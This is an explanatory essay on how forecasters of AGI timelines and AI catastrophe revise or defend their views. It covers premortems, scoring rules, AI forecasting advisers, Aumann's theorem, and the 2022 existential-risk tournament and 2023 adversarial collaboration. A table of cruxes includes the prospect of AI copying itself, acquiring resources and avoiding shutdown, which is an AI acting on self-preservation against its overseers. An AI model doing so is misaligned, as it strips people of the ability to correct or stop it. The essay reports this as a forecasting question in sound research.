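In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed. Each member privately writes down why, and the team then pools the reasons. AI forecasters could imagine that it is 2035 and their median forecast has turned out to be ten years off, first in one direction and then in the other. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary criticism did. Lower confidence helps only people who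 were overconfident, as the readers who answered Carlini's questions about AI clearly were. The experiment did not show that premortems make forecasts more accurate.

A group can also assign a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with real disagreement in experiments published in 2001. People who sincerely held the minority view prompted more original thinking than assigned advocates, who sometimes led others to think of more support for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found in 2002 that sincere dissent also did more to stop groups from seeking one-sided information, although an assigned advocate was better than no dissenter.

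Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues later measured whether groups got the right answer, using a hiring problem in which each member knew different facts and one candidate was the best. Groups whose members disagreed at the start found that candidate more often than groups that agreed on a worse one, even when no member had favoured the best candidate at first. Since a dissenter can help even when wrong, a group whose members all expect AGI around 2035 has reason to invite someone who honestly expects it in 2060, or next year, instead of asking a colleague to pretend to disagree. Structured debates try to solve the separate problem of how two people with such different views should argue.

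### After a forecast is public

Training and private estimates work best before anyone has taken a position. People commonly recommend four other practices for forecasts that are already public, but less evidence supports them.

Writing down what would change one's mind is probably the most popular practice. The closest test is again by Simonson and Staw, who found that people escalated their commitment to a failing course less if they had set a minimum target beforehand and knew that missing it should lead to a change of course. The failed replications concerned accountability, so they don't count directly against this result, but they are a reason to repeat the test. Tetlock's experts revised their views far less than their own earlier answers required, so a written promise may need someone else to enforce it.

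Scheduled reviews, like the AI Futures Project's roughly quarterly updates, could plausibly help people change their minds, but they are untested. A fixed date lets people revisit a forecast without first admitting that something has gone wrong. The most accurate forecasters in the IARPA tournament revised often, but requiring everyone to update on a schedule would not necessarily give them the same skill.

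More research supports handing the review to someone who did not make the forecast. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this idea in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). But the reviewer has to be a real outsider. In experiments described by the Kellogg School of Management (2009), people who felt a psychological connection to the first decision maker kept investing in that person's failing programme, even when it cost them money. The full paper, *Vicarious entrapment*, explains escalation, where people keep investing in their own failing decisions, as an attempt to prove that the first investment was right. People seem to do this for others too. A colleague from the same institute who admires the forecaster and has cited her date in talks would therefore be a poor choice of reviewer. So would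 a stranger who shares her view, if Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are right that people escalate because they prefer the option.

Outside review can also change how people behave before the review. In an experiment on project budgets, new managers were more sceptical than the original ones about projects that had overrun. Their subordinates expected this and understated costs even more in their first proposals. Forecasters who expect a hostile reviewer might similarly publish forecasts that are too vague to be proved wrong.

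The last practice is public scoring. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, see tournaments as a way to improve debate, because everyone faces the same questions and the scores show who was more accurate. Their evidence is about accuracy and does not establish that public scores make committed people more willing to revise their views. Deutsch and Gerard's results with signed sheets suggest that public scores could make them less willing.

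Whether forecasters revise their views may depend heavily on how they are scored. The tournament scored a forecaster's probability on every day a question was open and averaged the scores. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance, on a question that is open for 100 days, and strong evidence arrives after 40 days. If she moves to 80% at once and the event happens, her average Brier score (on the usual scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better) is 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.28. If she waits until day 80 to move, it is 0.52. This rule gives her a reason to update promptly, which she wouldn't have if a newspaper judged her only by her first forecast.

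### AI systems as advisers

An AI adviser might avoid some of these problems, since a forecaster can concede a point to it without any colleague knowing. In a trial published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with help from a language model. The researchers instructed one version to reason like a superforecaster and another to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. A control group used a weaker model that did not give numerical predictions. Both assistants improved people's accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group.

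Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. One unusual question had a large effect on the results, and without it the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The trial can't show whether people reasoned better or just moved towards the model's forecast. The participants also hadn't published forecasts on these questions, so they had no positions to defend.

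The systems have improved a great deal since then. In summer 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged that the best AI forecasters and the best human ones were too close to tell apart. An AI system came third in a seasonal tournament on Metaculus, behind two people. When the blog's author asked for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, one system gave 7%, another 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%. The first answer took five minutes and cost $8. Such systems usually run on one of a few leading language models, so agreement between two of them may be much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters.

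The same author then asked the systems about a treaty he cared about, in which the United States and China would agree to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His movement had recently put much of its money and effort into this. The systems gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided that they weren't good at this kind of question and kept hoping, though he admits that he rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

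His reason had some merit. AI forecasters have shown their accuracy mostly on short-term questions, and AI specialists did better than superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament. But he raised no such doubt about their forecast for colds, which also looked 14 years ahead. It would have helped him to ask, as Lord and his colleagues had their students do, whether he would have made the same judgment if the result had been different. In his case, that meant asking whether he would have called the treaty out of range if the systems had forecast 40%.

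In the trial most relevant to committed forecasters, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. So an AI system can change people's views on subjects they care about, at least when the evidence strongly supports its position. The evidence on AGI is much less one-sided, and a persuasive system could move forecasters towards a wrong date just as easily. The system's developer may also have a financial interest in what they conclude.

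Researchers could run a cheap, direct trial by recruiting people who have published AI timelines and giving them all the same critique. They would tell a random half that an AI system wrote it and the rest that a respected colleague did. Private estimates before and after would show which group changed its views more, and scores on related short-term questions would show whether the changes had improved accuracy.

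### A review by five forecasters

In an invented example, five people at a research group publish their forecasts for when AGI will arrive, with a median of 2035. At the same time, each writes down the date they would switch to if AI could complete month-long software projects with 80% success by the end of 2027. A system reaches that level in the spring of 2027.

The forecasters hold a review within two weeks, chaired by an economist from another institution who has never worked with them or endorsed their dates. Before anyone speaks, each forecaster privately sends her a new date, two sentences of reasoning and one objection to the date. She shows the group the dates and reasons without names, next to what they had promised. They discuss the differences for an hour, and then each privately sends her another date.

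| | Published | Promised | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2031 | 2030 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Marco | 2033 | 2031 | 2032 | 2032 |
| Olga | 2035 | 2032 | 2034 | 2032 |
| Priya | 2039 | 2034 | 2038 | 2035 |
| Tomas | 2045 | 2039 | 2045 | 2043 |
| Median | 2035 | 2032 | 2034 | 2032 |

Before the discussion, the median had moved by one year, although the forecasters' promises implied three. Olga had forgotten her written promise and returns to it. Priya realises that her main reason for 2038 was a talk she had given the month before, in which she defended 2039. Tomas has a better excuse. When he made his promise, he had not anticipated that a computer could check every project in the test, and most office work can't be checked that way. The others take this seriously, and it persuades Lena to move her forecast one year later, back to her published date.

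The chair should not insist on the promised dates, because Tomas's objection is new information, but she should not accept every objection either, since a clever person can always find one. She asks Tomas to name a result his objection would not apply to, and he writes down that he will move his forecast to 2038 if AI does a month of unscripted office work by the end of 2028.

The group publishes 2032 along with all five dates from before and after the discussion, so readers can see that the forecasters still disagree by 12 years and that Tomas started from 2045. Nobody knows yet whether 2032 is a better forecast than 2035, because the discussion may have corrected an error or introduced one. To find out whether discussion tends to improve their forecasts, they add a few questions to each review that will close within a year, and give private probabilities before and after discussing them.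 If the second set doesn't score better after twenty or thirty questions, the discussions are producing agreement without improving accuracy, and the group would do as well to average its first estimates without meeting.

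## Structured debates between forecasters who disagree about AI

The five colleagues in that example began with forecasts 14 years apart and probably shared most of their assumptions. Other informed people disagree about AI by a factor of a hundred or more, even after hearing each other's reasons. A theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to rule out such persistent disagreement.

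Aumann's agreement theorem shows that two people's estimates must be equal if they start from the same beliefs, revise them by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

The theorem works because an honest estimate contains information about the evidence behind it. Suppose Rita and Sam both start at even odds that an AI system will pass a certain test. Rita sees a result that is four times as likely if the system will pass, so she says 80%. Sam has separate evidence that is twice as likely if it will fail, so he says 33%. If they share only these estimates, each can still work out how strong the other's evidence is. Together, the evidence gives odds of 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, so both revise their estimates to 67%.

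If people start from different beliefs, sharing evidence may not bring their views closer. Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe this century a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) and another gives it 0.1% (1 to 999). Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The first moves to 50% and the second to 0.3%. Both have revised correctly, but they are further apart in percentage points than before. To move the second person from 0.1% to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming.

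*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on group decisions, calls the assumption of identical starting beliefs problematic. It adds that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge. Real people also don't revise their beliefs the way the theorem requires, as Tetlock found with his experts.

### The 2022 tournament

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to produce consensus estimates by combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' judgement. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts by Williams's count. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with participants working alone at first and later in teams.

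Forecasters cannot be paid after correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers could not rely on rewards for accuracy alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how they also offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other people's forecasts.

The table shows median forecasts for AI from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

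| Caused by AI, by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The tournament asked separately about extinction from any cause, which gave higher figures that people sometimes mistake for forecasts about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion between experts and superforecasters did not materially change either group's views. Yet the two groups often agreed about the near future. The median expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Both forecasts were too late, and it would be hard to guess from a five-year difference that one group thought extinction eight times as likely as the other did.

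Several people blamed the tournament itself. Damien Laird, a participant, noticed that his team wrote fewer comments and messages as the months passed. Another participant found it tedious at times and kept going partly for the money. Peter McCluskey had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain why he thought it was underhyped. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though the institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubted that people could absorb unfamiliar arguments in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

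### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change each person's view.

The institute picked 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the institute expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved them. The institute left out everyone in between, which made agreement harder to reach than it would be among forecasters in general.

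The project lasted eight weeks and paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive and questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

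| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments or the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the recent release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning something about base rates, namely how often other species died out after humans arose. The study had no comparison group that forecast twice without debating, so nobody can tell how much of the change the debate caused.

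Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, sceptics argued that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories about dangerous AI lack real examples. The concerned participants listed much the same points when asked for the sceptics' best arguments. The sceptics could also explain the others' worries about fast progress, careless competition between companies and the difficulty of giving AI safe goals.

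However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This is the reverse of the sceptics' own main argument, since each side treats its expected outcome as the default and asks the other to justify a long chain of events. The sceptics may have understood the other side's individual arguments better than its starting assumption.

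### How to value a crux

Participants and researchers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's views on the larger dispute. They collected about 250 candidate questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the most promising and about an hour on each of four questions.

A forecaster's own numbers determine what a crux is worth to her. Suppose she gives it a 20% chance of coming true, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. Her present estimate of the risk should then be

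0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

A "yes" would raise her estimate by 6.4 percentage points and a "no" would lower it by 1.6, so she would learn something either way. Rosenberg and colleagues measure how much on a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

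and the value of the crux is the amount by which she expects its answer to reduce her uncertainty:

*H*(3.6%) − [0.2 × *H*(10%) + 0.8 × *H*(2%)].

This is about 7.5% of *H*(3.6%), so resolving the crux would give her 7.5% as much information as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The study found similar percentages for the median participant's best crux, 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics.

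An alarming event can be a poor crux if people think it very unlikely. The median sceptic would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if, by 2030, AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. But the sceptics gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether it happened.

A good crux is an informative question whose answer would narrow a dispute, which requires people who disagree about the near future but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the transformation will happen, which one thinks 1% likely and the other 44%, so by 2030 they will almost agree whatever happens. If they had given the transformation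 the same chance, they could not expect learning the outcome to narrow the gap in percentage points, because each person's future estimate, averaged over the possible outcomes, equals her present one. The gap between those averages would therefore be the same as today's.

### The cruxes they found

The participants disagreed about both. The table gives medians for five of the questions, all with a 2030 deadline. Each figure is the median of separate answers, so the risks in a row may not average to the group's overall forecast.

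| Question | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
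| The median superforecaster gives AI-caused extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Answering the METR question would do the most to reduce disagreement, but the expected reduction is small. In one representative pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. They could expect the answer to narrow this gap by about one percentage point, or 5% of the gap. A "yes" would widen it, because the concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's only to 0.22%. But a "no" is likelier, and it would narrow the gap by lowering the concerned participant's estimate to 19.4%.

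Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would ignore the safety researchers completely, so that question was likely to push the groups further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though deference could also explain it. Either way, these questions don't identify the evidence that would change those people's minds.

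Some popular topics were almost useless as cruxes. Whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year made no difference to the median participant on either side. Participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

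The answer to the mathematics question may already be "yes", if results such as AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in 2026 meet its exact terms. By the participants' estimates, such results should hardly affect the dispute about catastrophe. Most of the other questions may stay open until the end of 2030, including the METR question, which is expected to narrow the dispute mainly if the answer is "no".

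### Similar risks on different dates

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. As in the Chicago study of economists, people who agreed that AI would become very capable disagreed about its consequences.

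Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. Over the whole period, the two groups' forecasts are fairly close, and they differ mainly in when they expect the harm.

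This difference helps explain why questions about 2030 settled so little. The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies would take a long time to adopt new systems. One concerned participant called the point about adoption the sceptics' most interesting and helpful. A sceptic named James (all names in the study are aliases) said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Someone who expects danger in those centuries and someone who expects it in 2045 could both reach 2030 without seeing anything that contradicts their forecasts.

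A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising her estimate to 1% by 2030, because the average of her possible future estimates would then exceed her current one. The answer to a near-term question can therefore raise her estimate substantially only if she thinks that answer is unlikely.

### Why so few minds changed

Participants in the 2023 project had far more support than those in the tournament and still changed their views little, which weakens the complaint that the tournament gave people too little time. The complaint still has some force, because the concerned group spent less than half as long on the project as the sceptics, and the institute's preparatory reading was for the sceptics. The institute itself wonders whether people would change their views more if they met in person or kept talking for longer.

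Karger and his co-authors suggest that the tournament's participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks that only much more capable systems are dangerous would forecast in the same way. The most worried people also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. That is an error whatever the true risk is, but it may only show that they knew few sceptics.

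Commenters on the 2023 results argued about which side had more reason to be stubborn. One thought it was the safety researchers, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters also have a reputation to protect.

Different starting points explain the results at least as well. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Two people with these starting points could assess the same evidence fairly and remain far apart, like the pair at 25% and 0.1%.

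The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One commenter asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on every subject or only on AI, which might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is no record to cite. Researchers could test this explanation by giving both groups a dispute on another subject, in which the sceptics would have to argue for a break with the past.

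Differences in values probably matter less. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. In the 2023 project, one sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. People who agree on this policy judgement can still disagree about facts and causes.

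Low convergence may also be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their opponents on joint studies. About 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often test the disputed point with an experiment, which is not possible for forecasts about the year 2100.

No later project appears to have repeated the 2023 design with AI forecasters, so the evidence comes from 22 people who debated just after GPT-4 came out. Different starting points and standards of evidence seem the most likely explanation for their disagreement, but a stubborn person could describe her position in the same terms. Participants recorded in advance how they would respond to each result on the cruxes, which offers a way to tell the two apart. If METR reports the dangerous abilities before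 2031 and a sceptic who said she would move to 1% stays at 0.1%, she will need a better explanation than her starting point, because she had already taken that into account when she gave the 1% figure.
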